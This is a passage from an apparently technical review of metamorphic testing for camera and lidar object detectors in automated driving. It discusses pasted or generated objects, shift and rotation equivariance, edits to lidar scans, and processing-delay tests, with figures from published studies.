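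They found 1,210 inconsistencies in 750,000 runs, or about one in 620. Added cars caused 877, added people 280 and colour changes only 53. Recolouring a car alters as many pixels as pasting in a car of the same size, so the amount of editing alone doesn't explain the failures. After they pasted a person in front of a bus, the model EfficientPS labelled the bus as a train. In a worse case, a pasted car partly hid a truck, and the same model labelled part of the truck as a building.

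The rate is low partly because only large errors count. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so one percentage point is about 21,000 pixels. A distant pedestrian 50 pixels high and 20 pixels wide covers at most 1,000. A model could completely miss that person after the car is added without reaching the threshold, whereas MetaOD's relation would count the loss in a detector's output. The score also includes the pasted object's own pixels, so some of the inconsistencies may be failures to recognise the new car rather than errors in the original scene.

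Woodlief and colleagues estimated how many failures came from unrealistic images by looking at every test with a drop of at least five points and a tenth of those with smaller drops. They counted an image as a false positive if any of the three of them considered it unrealistic.

| Model | Drop of 1 to 5 points | Drop of 5 to 10 points | Drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
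| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | none found |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | none found |

A developer would look at the largest drops first, but for the two models with the most inconsistencies, about half of these drops came from unrealistic images. The percentages in the last column are based on only 20 cases in total. Still, even with checks on perspective, position and brightness, a tester has to look at the picture before treating a large drop as a proven fault.

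Woodlief and colleagues tried to automate that last step by training a network on more than 48,000 original and edited images to filter out the unrealistic ones. The network learned to tell edited images from originals, but it couldn't tell which edits were realistic. Teaching it to do so would have required people to sort about 24,000 edited images by hand.

An unrealistic image matters less for MetaOD's relation than for a test of whether the detector recognises the pasted object. A badly lit car pasted 10 metres from a pedestrian does not make the pedestrian harder to see. But if the detector loses the pedestrian only when the pasted object has odd edges or impossible lighting, the fault may never show up on the road. Repeating each failed test with a more realistic version of the same object would show whether the failure depends on those flaws.

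### Whether a detection depends on the object or its background

MetaOD changes only a small part of the surroundings, whereas Tian and colleagues replaced everything except the object. They were concerned about results like those of an earlier study, in which a model labelled any picture with a bright background as "wolf". They proposed two relations, which require the output to stay similar when only the background changes and to differ when only the object is removed.

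They changed the background in 25 ways, by pasting the object onto 12 other images, blending it into the same 12 images with softer edges, or turning everything around it grey. They removed the object in 13 ways, by painting over it in one of nine colours, filling the gap with one of two standard repair tools, or filling it with the average or median colour of the surrounding pixels.

Tian and colleagues scored each detection using ground truth. Let u be the IoU between the detector's original box and the labelled object, and u′ the IoU between that object and the best-overlapping box after the edit. If the edit keeps the object, the score is 1 − max(0, u − u′)/u, or zero if the label has changed. If the edit removes the object, the score is max(0, u − u′)/u. They averaged the scores within each type of edit, then averaged the results separately for the three types that keep the object and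 the three that remove it. The mean of these two averages is the *object-relevancy score*.

Suppose a detector boxes a dog with an IoU of 0.8. On new backgrounds the IoU falls to 0.4, which gives a score of 0.5. When the dog is removed, the detector still draws a box in its place with an IoU of 0.6, which gives 0.25. The object-relevancy score is 0.375. Tian and colleagues classed any score up to 0.5 as low and counted how many of each model's correctly located detections scored that low.

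| Trained and tested on | Model | Detections with low scores |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 27.0% |
| COCO | SSD (ResNet-50) | 21.2% |
| COCO | YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 15.1% |
| COCO | YOLOv3 (MobileNets) | 29.1% |
| Pascal VOC | Faster R-CNN | 28.3% |
| Pascal VOC | SSD (MobileNets) | 21.5% |
| Pascal VOC | SSD (VGG-16) | 14.4% |
| Pascal VOC | SSD (ResNet-50) | 16.7% |
| Pascal VOC | YOLOv3 (MobileNets) | 17.4% |
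| Pascal VOC | YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 8.5% |

The names in brackets are the networks that extract features from the image. On both datasets, YOLOv3 had about twice as many low scores with MobileNets, a network designed for phones, as with the larger Darknet-53. The MobileNets version is also less accurate on ordinary images, so it may be worse at handling unusual images in general.

A detector can score low because it loses the dog whenever the background changes, or because it still reports a dog after the dog has been removed. A detector that misses the dog on every new background but correctly reports nothing after the removal gets 0 for one half and 1 for the other, which gives a combined score of 0.5 and still counts as low. The combined percentage doesn't distinguish the two failures, even though a car that fails to detect a child in an unfamiliar setting poses a different danger from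 one that brakes for a child who isn't there.

The removal test has a further weakness. If a tester fills a dog's outline with solid red, the shape still has ears and a tail, so a detector that reports a dog there may be responding to the dog's shape and not to the background. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a related experiment that places plain white and grey ovals in street photographs, on the reasoning that a detector that reports an object there must be relying heavily on the sharp edge. The removal formula as published also doesn't check the label. If the dog was lying on a sofa and the detector now boxes the sofa, the overlap can make it seem that the dog is still detected.

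Tian and colleagues asked people whether low scores pointed to real problems, but only for image classification, where a model gives one label to the whole picture. Five students looked at 100 images that a classifier had labelled correctly despite a low score, along with a visualisation of the areas it had relied on. Removing answers given with little confidence left 80 results, and at least one student found a problem in 49 of them. They did not check the detection percentages this way. The title of the later journal version, accepted in 2021, mentions only image classification.

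Using the background isn't always a fault. People recognise a blurred shape at the end of a street as a car partly because it is on a street, and a detector that ignored the surroundings would probably miss more small and distant objects. Relying on the background becomes a fault when the detector misses a large, clear object in an unusual place, but Tian and colleagues' percentages don't separate objects by size.

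### Letting a generative model draw the object

Image generators can now draw a new object into a photograph. *AutoMT* (2025), a system for testing automated driving, uses FLUX.1-Fill for this. The model takes a written description and a mask marking the area to change, and it matches the lighting and shadows to the rest of the picture, which addresses two of the faults that Woodlief and colleagues found in their pasted cars. AutoMT then passes the edited image to a second model, VISTA, which generates a driving video. The video suits tests of the whole driving system, but it is a poor basis for MetaOD's relation because the other cars and pedestrians in the later frames are also generated and may change.

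The position paper *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) proposes using another generator, Stable Diffusion, to change the roadside scenery while keeping the lane's direction. One of its relations requires the detected objects to stay the same within a tolerance. This is similar to Tian and colleagues' background test, but uses plausible scenery instead of flat grey.

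Generators sometimes fill the mask with more road or pavement instead of an object, a problem that doesn't arise with cut-outs. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* describes filtering out such images before testing. It tests whether five detectors of a recent type, which look for whatever a written prompt describes, find the inserted object. Without the filtering, a detector could be marked wrong for finding nothing on an empty patch of road. MetaOD's relation is less sensitive to this problem because it doesn't depend on the detector finding the inserted object.

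Distorted objects are another problem. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), which uses edited images to train vehicle detectors, shows an example with an unrealistically enlarged barrel. It tries to reduce such artefacts by blurring the image slightly or passing it through a generator again. Another detector, GroundingDINO, supplies the bounding boxes for the edited images, while the class labels carry over from the source images. People then review the results and correct false or missing detections.

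*Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (Boreiko, 2023) generates entire scenes from descriptions, so its tests have no source photograph. One description, of a brown sports car driving through a forest in the morning, was used to generate 16 images with different random seeds. Faster R-CNN detected a car in only one of them. A tester could treat these images as follow-ups of one another, since all of them should contain a car. But this is a single illustration that combines a tilted view with a heavily reduced image size, so the result does not estimate how often the detector misses cars in general.

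The closest recent result to MetaOD's is more favourable to the detector. *MObI* (2025), which edits camera and lidar data together, replaced 372 objects with newly generated versions in the same positions and ran BEVFusion, a detector that uses both sensors, on the edited scenes. BEVFusion's boxes for the other objects stayed almost identical. However, replacing an object this way changes the scene much less than adding one, as MetaOD does.

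Testers who use a generator also have to make sure that it changes only the masked area. Many generators compress the entire image and rebuild it, which can alter fine detail everywhere, including in a distant pedestrian only a few pixels wide. Copying the original pixels back into the area outside the mask prevents this, although it can leave a visible seam around the new object.

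## Shifting, flipping and scaling an image and expecting the boxes to follow

Pasting an object into a photograph may make it look unreal, but shifting, mirroring or resizing the whole photograph mostly avoids that problem. The boxes should change in the same way as the image. This relation is called equivariance and is written D(T(x)) = T(D(x)), where D is the detector, T is the transformation and x is the image. Detectors break it easily, sometimes after a shift of one pixel.

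### Where each box should go

The coordinates (x1, y1, x2, y2) give a box's top left and bottom right corners, measured from the top left of an image W pixels wide.

| Change to the image | Expected box |
|---|---|
| Shift by a pixels right and b pixels down | (x1 + a, y1 + b, x2 + a, y2 + b) |
| Horizontal flip | (W − x2, y1, W − x1, y2) |
| Scaling by a factor s | (s·x1, s·y1, s·x2, s·y2) |

A horizontal flip turns a box's right edge into its left edge, so the new left coordinate comes from x2. In an image 640 pixels wide, a box from x = 100 to x = 180 becomes a box from x = 460 to x = 540.

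Scaling works as a test only within limits. Shrinking an image removes detail, so a detector that misses a pedestrian reduced from 20 pixels to 8 may have had too little detail to detect it. Many detectors also resize every image to a standard size first, which can undo the tester's change.

A given position error lowers IoU less for a wide box than for a narrow one, which matters more here than in the earlier tests because every box moves. If a box w pixels wide lands d pixels too far to one side, its IoU with the expected box is (w − d)/(w + d). A 4-pixel error therefore gives an IoU of 96/104, or 0.92, for a 100-pixel box and 12/20, or 0.6, for a 16-pixel box, so only the wider box passes a threshold of 0.7. This is partly reasonable, because if both boxes show cars 1.8 metres wide, 4 pixels correspond to 7 centimetres on the near car and 45 on the distant one. But testers who count violations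 should report them by object size, or small objects will dominate the count.

Rotation is harder because an ordinary image box has to stay upright. If a box of 100 by 50 pixels is rotated by 10 degrees, the smallest upright box that encloses it measures about 107 by 67 pixels and has 43% more area. A correct detector may draw a smaller box, since most objects don't fill the corners of their boxes. For an ellipse that exactly fits the original box, the tight box after rotation is about 99 by 52 pixels. Its IoU with the enclosing box is only 0.72, so a perfect detection would fail a strict threshold. Quarter turns avoid this problem because they only swap the box's width and height.

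### Borders, arrows and text

A shift to the right pushes objects at the right edge partly or wholly out of the picture. The tester has to trim their expected boxes to the frame and drop those with little left to see. A trimmed box can still be too tall. If the raised arm of a crane leaves the picture, the trimmed box still reaches the height of the arm, while a correct box fits only the cab. The shift also opens a strip on the left that the tester must fill. Cutting both images out of a larger photograph fills it with real scenery, but that scenery may contain new objects, and the tester should not count the boxes around them as extra.

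Some changes alter what the scene means. A flip turns a left arrow into a right arrow and makes text unreadable, so the tester has to change the expected label along with the box or leave such objects out. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023), which presents a tool for plotting how a model's performance changes as its input moves or turns, gives an example with handwritten digits. A network trained only on upright digits classified a 6 turned by 170 degrees as a 9. A second network, trained on rotated digits, still favoured the right answer for both digits, probably because the 9s in that dataset have a straighter side. For handwriting in general, it would be unreasonable to require the same label after any rotation.

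### What a one-pixel shift does

In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) tested three detectors on the 5,000 validation images of COCO. They placed each image on a slightly larger black background, first at a starting position and then shifted one pixel across, one pixel down, and one pixel in both directions. Because the background was larger than the image, the shifts cut off none of the image and added no new scenery.

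Manfredi and Wang then estimated how high and how low AP could go with the most or least favourable position chosen for each image. Because AP ranks the detections from all images together, an exact answer would require trying all 2^10,000 combinations. They instead went through the images one at a time, keeping the position that gave the best (or worst) overall AP. The figures below use an IoU threshold of 0.5. The last column comes from DOTA, a set of aerial photographs on which they retrained the detectors.

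| Detector | AP, unshifted | Worst | Best | Gap | Gap on DOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 | 5.8 |

The gaps are about as large as the differences between the detectors. In one example, RetinaNet labelled the same animal an elephant at one position and a cow at another.

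These are extremes, picked in hindsight using ground truth. The unshifted score lies near the middle of each range, so shifting every image by one pixel in the same direction would probably leave AP almost unchanged, because gains in some images would cancel losses in others. A tester who compares only average scores would miss these violations.

On a sample of 100 images, the gap for RetinaNet grew from 6.2 points with shifts of up to one pixel to 21.5 points with shifts of up to 15 pixels. This doesn't prove that longer shifts do more harm, because the number of possible positions also rose from 4 to 256, and the best and worst of 256 results will normally be further apart than the best and worst of four.

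False alarms are less of a concern with this relation than with pasted objects. A one-pixel shift is reversible and leaves both images equally natural, so the tester can treat either one as the source and the other as the follow-up. If the detector is right on only one of them, it has made a mistake on an ordinary photograph, unless people would also disagree about the object.

### Why convolutional detectors break the relation

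A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so if an image shifts by whole pixels, the convolution's output shifts with it, except near the edges. Downsampling can break this property. Networks downsample to save computation, repeatedly shrinking their internal maps, for instance by keeping every second value. *Investigating Shift Equivalence of Convolutional Neural Networks in Industrial Defect Segmentation* (2023), a study of networks that outline flaws in manufactured products, gives the example of the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. Keeping the first, third and fifth values leaves 1, 3, 3. After a one-pixel shift, the network keeps 2, 4, 2 instead, so the peak of 4 appears only in the shifted version. This effect, called *aliasing*, occurs when samples are too far apart to capture the detail in the signal.

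If the shift is a multiple of the sampling distance, the network keeps the same values as before. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found this pattern in image classifiers, whose accuracy peaked at shifts that matched the sampling distance and dropped in between. In a network that halves its feature maps five times, a shift of 32 or 64 pixels lines the grids up again and may hide the fault, so testers should avoid such shifts.

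The detector's output also lies on a grid. RetinaNet starts from *anchors*, preset boxes at regular positions, and its finest grid has one position for every 8 pixels. In training, a small movement can take an object from one anchor to the next. CenterNet uses no anchors but still has only one output position for every 4 pixels. When Manfredi and Wang gave it an output for every pixel, its gap shrank only from 8.1 to 7.6 points, so the coarse output explains little of the gap.

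Padding is another cause. The software adds zeros around the image so that the filters have values to process at the edges, and a network can use these zeros to derive an object's absolute position. Position is a useful clue in COCO, where photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and the sky is at the top. Aerial photographs lack these patterns, which may be why the gaps on DOTA are smaller, though most of the gap remains. *Zone Evaluation* (2023) studies the same bias by measuring a detector's performance separately in different zones of the image, which avoids running the detector several times on every image.

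Finally, a small change in confidence scores can reorder the boxes. The NERO study found one position from which a slight further shift made Faster R-CNN's result much worse. The detector proposed three boxes both times, including a good one with an IoU of about 0.7, but that box had the highest confidence only before the further shift.

### How much training and redesign can remove

The most direct remedy for aliasing is to blur the internal maps slightly before shrinking them. Manfredi and Wang retrained two detectors this way. Faster R-CNN's gap fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points with almost no change in accuracy. For RetinaNet, the gap in AP averaged over ten IoU thresholds fell from 2.2 to 1.4 points, but the AP itself dropped from 36.5 to 35.2. (RetinaNet's printed gap at the 0.5 threshold, 3.4 points, contradicts the printed best and worst scores, which are 7.2 points apart.)

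*Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) uses a blur that preserves edges better and reports more consistent output. Its consistency measure is close to a metamorphic test. It runs the model on two random crops of the same COCO image, pairs each object in one crop with the object that overlaps it most in the other, and counts how many pairs agree.

Training on shifted images also helps. In the NERO study, one version of Faster R-CNN was trained only on crops of 128 by 128 pixels with the main object in the centre, and another on crops shifted at random by up to 64 pixels. The first worked well only when the object was near the centre, while the second worked about equally well at almost every position on average, though it still did badly at some positions in single images. CenterNet was the only one of Manfredi and Wang's detectors trained with random cropping, and it had the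 largest gap. But it also removes duplicate boxes differently from the others, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of cropping.

NERO also offers a substitute for ground truth, called *consensus*. The tester runs the detector on many shifted copies of an image, shifts the resulting boxes back, averages their corners and uses the average as the reference for each output. The study compares plots based on consensus and on ground truth for only one image, where they look much alike. Like metamorphic relations, consensus cannot reveal a mistake that the detector repeats on every copy.

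Other designs try to guarantee consistency. In the example above, the network could always keep the half of the row with the larger sum of squares. That half is 2, 4, 2 (24 against 19), both before and after a shift. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) applies this idea to transformers, which have their own grid problem because they cut the image into square patches. Its networks gave the same class after every tested shift. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) also reached 100% consistency with four transformer designs, in both classification and segmentation.

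Such guarantees usually cover whole-pixel, *circular* shifts, in which a column pushed off the right edge reappears on the left. Objects in a video also move by fractions of a pixel. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested three versions of a transformer classifier called XCiT-Small. The ordinary version's prediction stayed the same after 89.8% of random half-pixel shifts, compared with 94.0% for a version that selects its samples as described above and 99.4% for a version redesigned to suppress aliasing. The redesign lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

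Circular shifts are realistic for a 360-degree camera, but an ordinary camera that turns slightly loses a strip of scenery on one side and gains one on the other. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) states that no guarantee is possible in that case, because the object may leave the frame. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested realistic one-pixel shifts. They used a network's internal description of an image to find the most similar of 1,300 other images of the same class. For DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large models trained on huge image collections, some one-pixel shift changed the match for about 40% of images. For a network with a guarantee for circular shifts, the figure was about 10%.

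The lookup is a more sensitive test than checking the class label. A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 2.4% of images. Shifman and Weiss cut the lookup failures to about 5% by using a fixed rule to choose which part of the image the network sees, but a detector can't use this method so easily, because it would miss the objects outside the chosen part.

All these transformer results concern classification or segmentation. No one seems to have repeated Manfredi and Wang's experiment on a transformer-based detector. A classifier's consistency doesn't reliably predict a detector's, because a box can drift or fall in the ranking while its class stays the same.

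### Traffic lights that move, turn and change colour

In TigAug, Lu and colleagues apply equivariance to single objects. Five of its twelve changes alter the traffic lights themselves, and each of these five changes has its own expected output.

| Change | What the tool does | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Slides a light sideways by its own width | The box moves by the same distance |
| Add | Pastes in a copy of a light | One more box with the same state |
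| Recolour | Swaps red and green, leaves yellow | The same box with the state swapped |
| Rotate | Turns a light by 90 degrees | Width and height change places around the same centre |
| Scale | Adds a margin around the image and shrinks it to its old size | A smaller box |

Traffic rules require the red lamp to be at the top or on the left, so TigAug rotates horizontal lights clockwise and vertical ones counterclockwise. A left arrow on a horizontal light then points up, so TigAug relabels it as "straight ahead". TigAug moves a light by only its own width to keep it near its post.

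The published formula for scaling must contain a mistake. It shrinks each box around its own centre, but shrinking the whole image also moves the box. Suppose the tool adds 160 pixels on each side of an image 1,280 pixels wide and shrinks the result back to 1,280. A light centred at x = 210 moves to (210 + 160) × 0.8 = 296, while the formula leaves it at 210. With expected boxes that far off, even perfect detections would fail. But scaling caused the smallest loss of mAP of all twelve changes, 17.1%, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula and not in the software.

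Lu and colleagues trained YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD on two datasets of street images, LISA and Bosch. Some models missed the altered light or drew a box far from it. Others found the altered light but missed or mislabelled one that the tool hadn't touched, much as MetaOD's pasted objects affected detections elsewhere in the image. Rotation caused the largest loss, 63.9%, which may be due more to the models' unfamiliarity with horizontal lights than to their sensitivity to change. The LISA images come from California, where most traffic lights are vertical, so a model trained on them has seen few horizontal ones. Failing to detect horizontal lights may not matter much for a car that will only drive in California.

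People also judged between 32% and 56% of the images unnatural for seven of the twelve changes, including every change to the lights except scaling. For the altered lights, this was often because the labelled box was larger than the light, so the tool left visible traces where it blended the light back in.

Retraining reversed most of the drop in score. After training on images from all twelve changes, YOLOv5 scored 0.608 on the altered LISA images, close to the original model's 0.615 on unaltered ones. But TigAug made both the training and test images, so the model may partly have learned to handle its editing. Real photographs of horizontal traffic lights would be a better test.

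Tang and colleagues describe an earlier test with a similar relation, in which Bai and colleagues (2021) changed the colour of traffic lights and required the recognised state to change accordingly. That test filled the lamp with a single colour, such as pure red, whereas TigAug shifts the hue of the existing pixels, which Lu and colleagues consider more realistic. Neither account gives the earlier test's results or names Apollo as the system tested, and Zhang and colleagues' 2023 test of Apollo's camera software concerned obstacles, so these sources give no figure for violations in Apollo's traffic-light recognition.

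Apollo's design would also require different relations. According to Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, the software calculates where each expected light should appear in the image, then searches a larger rectangle around that position. If the network finds no light there, Apollo records the state as unknown and skips colour recognition. A tester who shifts the camera image but not the calculated positions can push a light out of the rectangle, and "unknown" would then be a reasonable answer. Apollo should also ignore an added light, because it selects among the lights it finds by score, position and shape. Recolouring a light in place avoids both problems.

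### Cuboids in a lidar scan

Rotation is simpler in a point cloud, because a cuboid can turn with its object. A cuboid has a centre (x, y, z), with x pointing ahead of the sensor and y to the left, and a heading θ. Turning the scan by an angle α about the vertical axis moves the centre to (x cos α − y sin α, x sin α + y cos α, z) and changes the heading to θ + α. The size stays the same. After a turn of 30 degrees, a car that was 10 metres straight ahead should appear 8.7 metres ahead and 5 metres to the left, with its heading also turned by 30 degrees. A left-right flip changes y to −y and θ to −θ. The tester should check the heading separately, since a car detected as facing the opposite way can still have an IoU of 1.

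A spinning lidar scans every direction in much the same way, so a rotated scan still looks like a real one. Shifting a scan sideways or moving a single vehicle within it is less realistic, because the density of points and the gaps behind objects depend on the distance from the sensor.

Lidar detectors commonly divide space into small boxes called *voxels*, aligned with the car. When the scan turns, the points fall into different voxels, and filters that have learned to recognise a car facing forward may not recognise it at an angle. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a detector, TED, to deal with this. TED works as follows:

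1. It makes six copies of the scan, combining three rotations with two reflections (flipped and unflipped).
2. It processes all six with the same network weights.
3. It turns the resulting maps, seen from above, back into line with one another and keeps the highest value at each position.
4. It proposes cuboids from the combined map, then refines each one with features from all six copies.

If the input turns by one of the built-in angles, the network should in principle receive the same six copies in a different order. The highest value doesn't depend on the order, so the combined map turns with the scan. This isn't guaranteed at angles in between. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that TED is not strictly equivariant, because it uses a limited number of transformations and divides the points into voxels.

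On KITTI's validation set, the lidar-only version of TED reached an AP of 87.91 for moderately difficult cars, up from 85.29 for the detector it builds on. Of that gain, 0.43 points came from a separate technique that creates sparse, distant-looking training examples from nearby objects. Wu and colleagues also applied six combinations of rotation and flipping to the scans and found TED's accuracy steadier than the original detector's. TED has six transformations built in. If the test used the same six, it favoured TED, and angles in between would be a harder test. The comparison also measured AP instead of counting violations.

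Building more rotation angles into TED should bring it closer to full equivariance, but each one slows it down. With three rotations, TED processes 11.1 scans a second on a single graphics card, just enough to keep up with a lidar that produces ten. A fourth rotation raises AP by only 0.04 points and lowers the speed to 9.3 scans a second.

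## Adding, removing and reshaping vehicles in lidar scans

Rotating a whole lidar scan keeps it realistic, but tests the detector only on the vehicles already in it. A tester has to edit part of the scan to find out whether one more parked car would confuse the detector. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* gives relations for two such edits. Let D(s) be the detections in scan s, and b the correct cuboid for an object e. If the tester inserts e, the output should be D(s) ∪ {b}, the old detections plus the new object. If the tester deletes e, the output should be D(s) \ {b}, the old detections without that object. The insertion relation is stricter than MetaOD's, which lets the detector miss the inserted object. A badly made car is therefore more likely to cause a false alarm under the stricter relation.

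### What a believable edit requires

A spinning lidar sends pulses at fixed angles, so they spread apart with distance. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high returns about 1,100 points at 10 metres. At 40 metres it returns about 70, because the number of points falls with the square of the distance. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) shows a real car that returned 56, then 518, then 698 points as it approached.

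A tester who copies a nearby car to a distant spot therefore has to thin out its points. The easiest way to avoid this is to rotate the car around the sensor at a constant distance, which also keeps the same side of the car facing the sensor. But the rotation also changes the car's heading, so a car that was driving along the road may end up pointing across it.

The new car must also hide whatever is behind it. A pulse normally stops at the first solid surface, so the tester has to delete the original points that lie beyond the car on the same lines of sight. The car's shadow can be long. If the lidar is 1.8 metres above the road and the car's roof is 1.5 metres high and 10 metres away, a pulse that just clears the roof has dropped only 30 centimetres and reaches the road 60 metres from the sensor. If the shadow hides a pedestrian, the detector is right to stop reporting them, and the tester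 must remove them from the expected output.

An inserted car can hide objects behind it, and an existing van may hide part of the new car. Ray casting handles both cases by following each pulse to the first surface it meets. Tools such as *MultiTest* (2024), which insert objects to test systems that combine several sensors, must also make the camera image match the lidar scan.

Deleting a car is harder in one respect, because the lidar never measured what was behind it. Removing the car's points leaves a hole where the car was and an empty shadow behind it. If the detector still reports a car there, it may be reacting to the shadow. The tester can fill the gap by extending the surrounding road surface or by copying points from another scan that shows the background. A generative model could also fill it, but *L3DR* (Liu et al., 2026) describes typical errors in lidar scans that such models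 generate as 2D images. Flat surfaces become wavy, and false surfaces join the edges of objects to the background.

The car's wheels should also touch the ground, including on a slope, and the car shouldn't overlap a wall. The tester can check both more easily with a dataset such as *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019), which labels every point in KITTI's 360-degree scans. The labels show which nearby points are road and exactly which belong to the car being moved.

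Reshaping a vehicle is useful because models tend to fail on objects unlike those in their training data (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2023). Stretching the existing points apart isn't enough. A car enlarged by 20% in width and height has 44% more visible area, so it should return about 44% more points, and the extra points must lie on the paths of real pulses.

Even with the right geometry, an edited scan can lack the irregularities of a real one. Manivasagam et al. (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, found that simulated scans need missing points, multiple echoes and spurious returns to match real ones. *LiDARsim* (2020) shows how much realism can matter when training models to label vehicles. When tested on real scans, a model trained on scans from CARLA, a driving simulator, reached a vehicle IoU of 0.36, compared with 0.79 for one trained on simulated scans built from real recordings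 and 0.81 for one trained on real scans. These figures show the effect of training data, but a detector trained on real scans may also fail on a crude simulation for reasons that never arise on the road.

### Fifty thousand edited scans

In *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) apply *mutations*, or edits, to real scans instead of building scenes from scratch. Each mutation must preserve "realism invariants", which are properties that real scans have, such as the density and shadow rules above. The aim is to produce realistic scans that are rare in existing datasets.

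They generated more than 50,000 test inputs for five lidar perception systems and found errors that could have real consequences on the road. The tool also creates the test oracle automatically. In Woodlief's earlier study of street photographs, the tool edited the human labels along with the picture. The same approach suits lidar, because a program that inserts a car can record which points it added and removed. People therefore only have to label the original scan.

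Christian and colleagues describe their rate of false positives as low, but their summary doesn't give a number. A low rate can still mean a lot of wasted work if it is a percentage of all tests rather than of reported failures. Suppose 50,000 tests expose 500 real failures and flawed edits cause another 250. The false alarms are only 0.5% of the tests but a third of the reported failures. The photograph study showed that the share can be higher among the most serious failures, so a developer would also want that figure. The *Artifact* (2023) accompanying Christian and colleagues' study includes the tool and versions of all five systems, so others can check these rates.

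The five systems probably label every point instead of outputting cuboids. Christian and colleagues call them "perception systems", which could mean either, but the photograph study tested models that label every pixel, the image equivalent of labeling every point.

Point labels make the outputs easier to compare because each unedited point appears in both scans, so the tester can check its label directly, without matching boxes or choosing an IoU threshold. But as with pixels, an average over all points can hide the loss of a whole pedestrian, while mislabelling the edge of a large building affects many points but may not matter for driving.

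Labels such as "car" don't separate one car from the next. If a detector merges two parked cars into one cuboid, it violates a relation on boxes, but a system that labels all their points "car" has made no mistake. Failure rates for the two kinds of system are therefore not comparable.

### How much 181,547 inconsistencies reveal

Ju, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a simpler tool, *TauLiM*, around a single metamorphic relation. It configures the point cloud, filters coordinates and inserts objects in a way meant to preserve the physical characteristics of lidar data. They wanted more varied test data because existing datasets contain too few objects of too few types. To test detectors, they compared the augmented data with the original dataset.

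*MetaLiDAR* (2024) defines a metamorphic relation for each of insertion, deletion and geometric changes. It automatically compared the source and follow-up outputs of five object detectors and found 181,547 inconsistencies. Because the detectors draw boxes around objects, a lost car counts as one error even if it has few lidar points.

As with MetaOD's violations, the total number of inconsistencies means little without the number of tests. The total comes to about 36,300 inconsistencies per detector. If each detector processed 40,000 pairs of scans and each pair counted at most once, about 91% of the pairs failed. With 4 million pairs, the failure rate would be 0.9%. One pair can also contribute several inconsistencies if the tool counts each affected object separately.

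Duplicates inflate such totals too. A parked car that stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 scans. If a detector stops detecting it whenever the tester places another car alongside, one weakness produces 50 inconsistencies. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023) describes a contest for tools that test simulated cars, which avoided this problem by rewarding varied failures, because similar ones probably expose the same issue repeatedly. A lidar tester could likewise group failures by vehicle and type of edit, then count the groups. The tester would also need to check a random sample of the failures for false alarms.

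Combining results from different kinds of edits also hides differences between detectors. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of deliberate attacks on lidar detectors, found that models better at resisting phantom points tended to be worse at detecting a real object after an attacker had removed some of its points (R² = 0.87). In these removal attacks the object is still on the road, so the detector should report it, whereas after a realistic deletion it should not. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), detectors that group points into vertical pillars coped well with small shifts in the points but were vulnerable to added ones, while two more powerful detectors were sensitive to the small shifts. A test made up mostly of insertions could therefore rank detectors differently from one made up mostly of reshaped vehicles.

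MetaLiDAR also reports that retraining models on edited scans made them more robust. As with TigAug's traffic lights, a test on real scans of unusual vehicles would show whether the improvement extends beyond the tool's own edits.

### Edits that make detection slower

A detector can output all the right boxes but take too long. If L(x) is the time it takes to process scan x and T(x) is the edited scan, a tester can require L(T(x)) ≤ L(x) + ε, where ε is an acceptable delay. Pham and colleagues' tool, ADPerf, makes the same comparison between original and edited scans, though they don't call it a metamorphic relation. A busier scene may reasonably take longer to process, so a violation is a clearer fault if the detector also misses its deadline. At ten scans a second, the detector has 100 milliseconds before the next scan arrives.

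Pham and colleagues first measured the performance of the unedited software. On nuScenes recordings, Apollo 7 took an average of 116 milliseconds to detect objects in a lidar scan, compared with 8 for camera detection and 4 for fusion. The nuScenes lidar produces 20 scans a second, twice Apollo's default rate, and Apollo dropped 52.7% of them. When Apollo finishes a scan, it processes the newest one available and discards any others that arrived in the meantime. Its fusion software waits for the lidar results, so slow lidar detection also delays the camera's results.

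ADPerf then makes three kinds of changes to the labelled obstacles:

- **Added points.** It scatters points in a strip 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres wide beside each obstacle, in proportion to the obstacle's own points. For a car with 698 points, the narrowest strip gets 40.
- **Added obstacles.** It copies existing obstacles to positions about 3 metres away.
- **Moved obstacles.** It shifts obstacles towards one another by 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres.

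Pham and colleagues tested PointPillars and CenterPoint, the types of detector that Apollo and Autoware use. They ran versions from OpenPCDet, a public collection of lidar models, outside the two driving systems. ADPerf therefore estimates the numbers of dropped scans by adding up the delays until they exceed a threshold.

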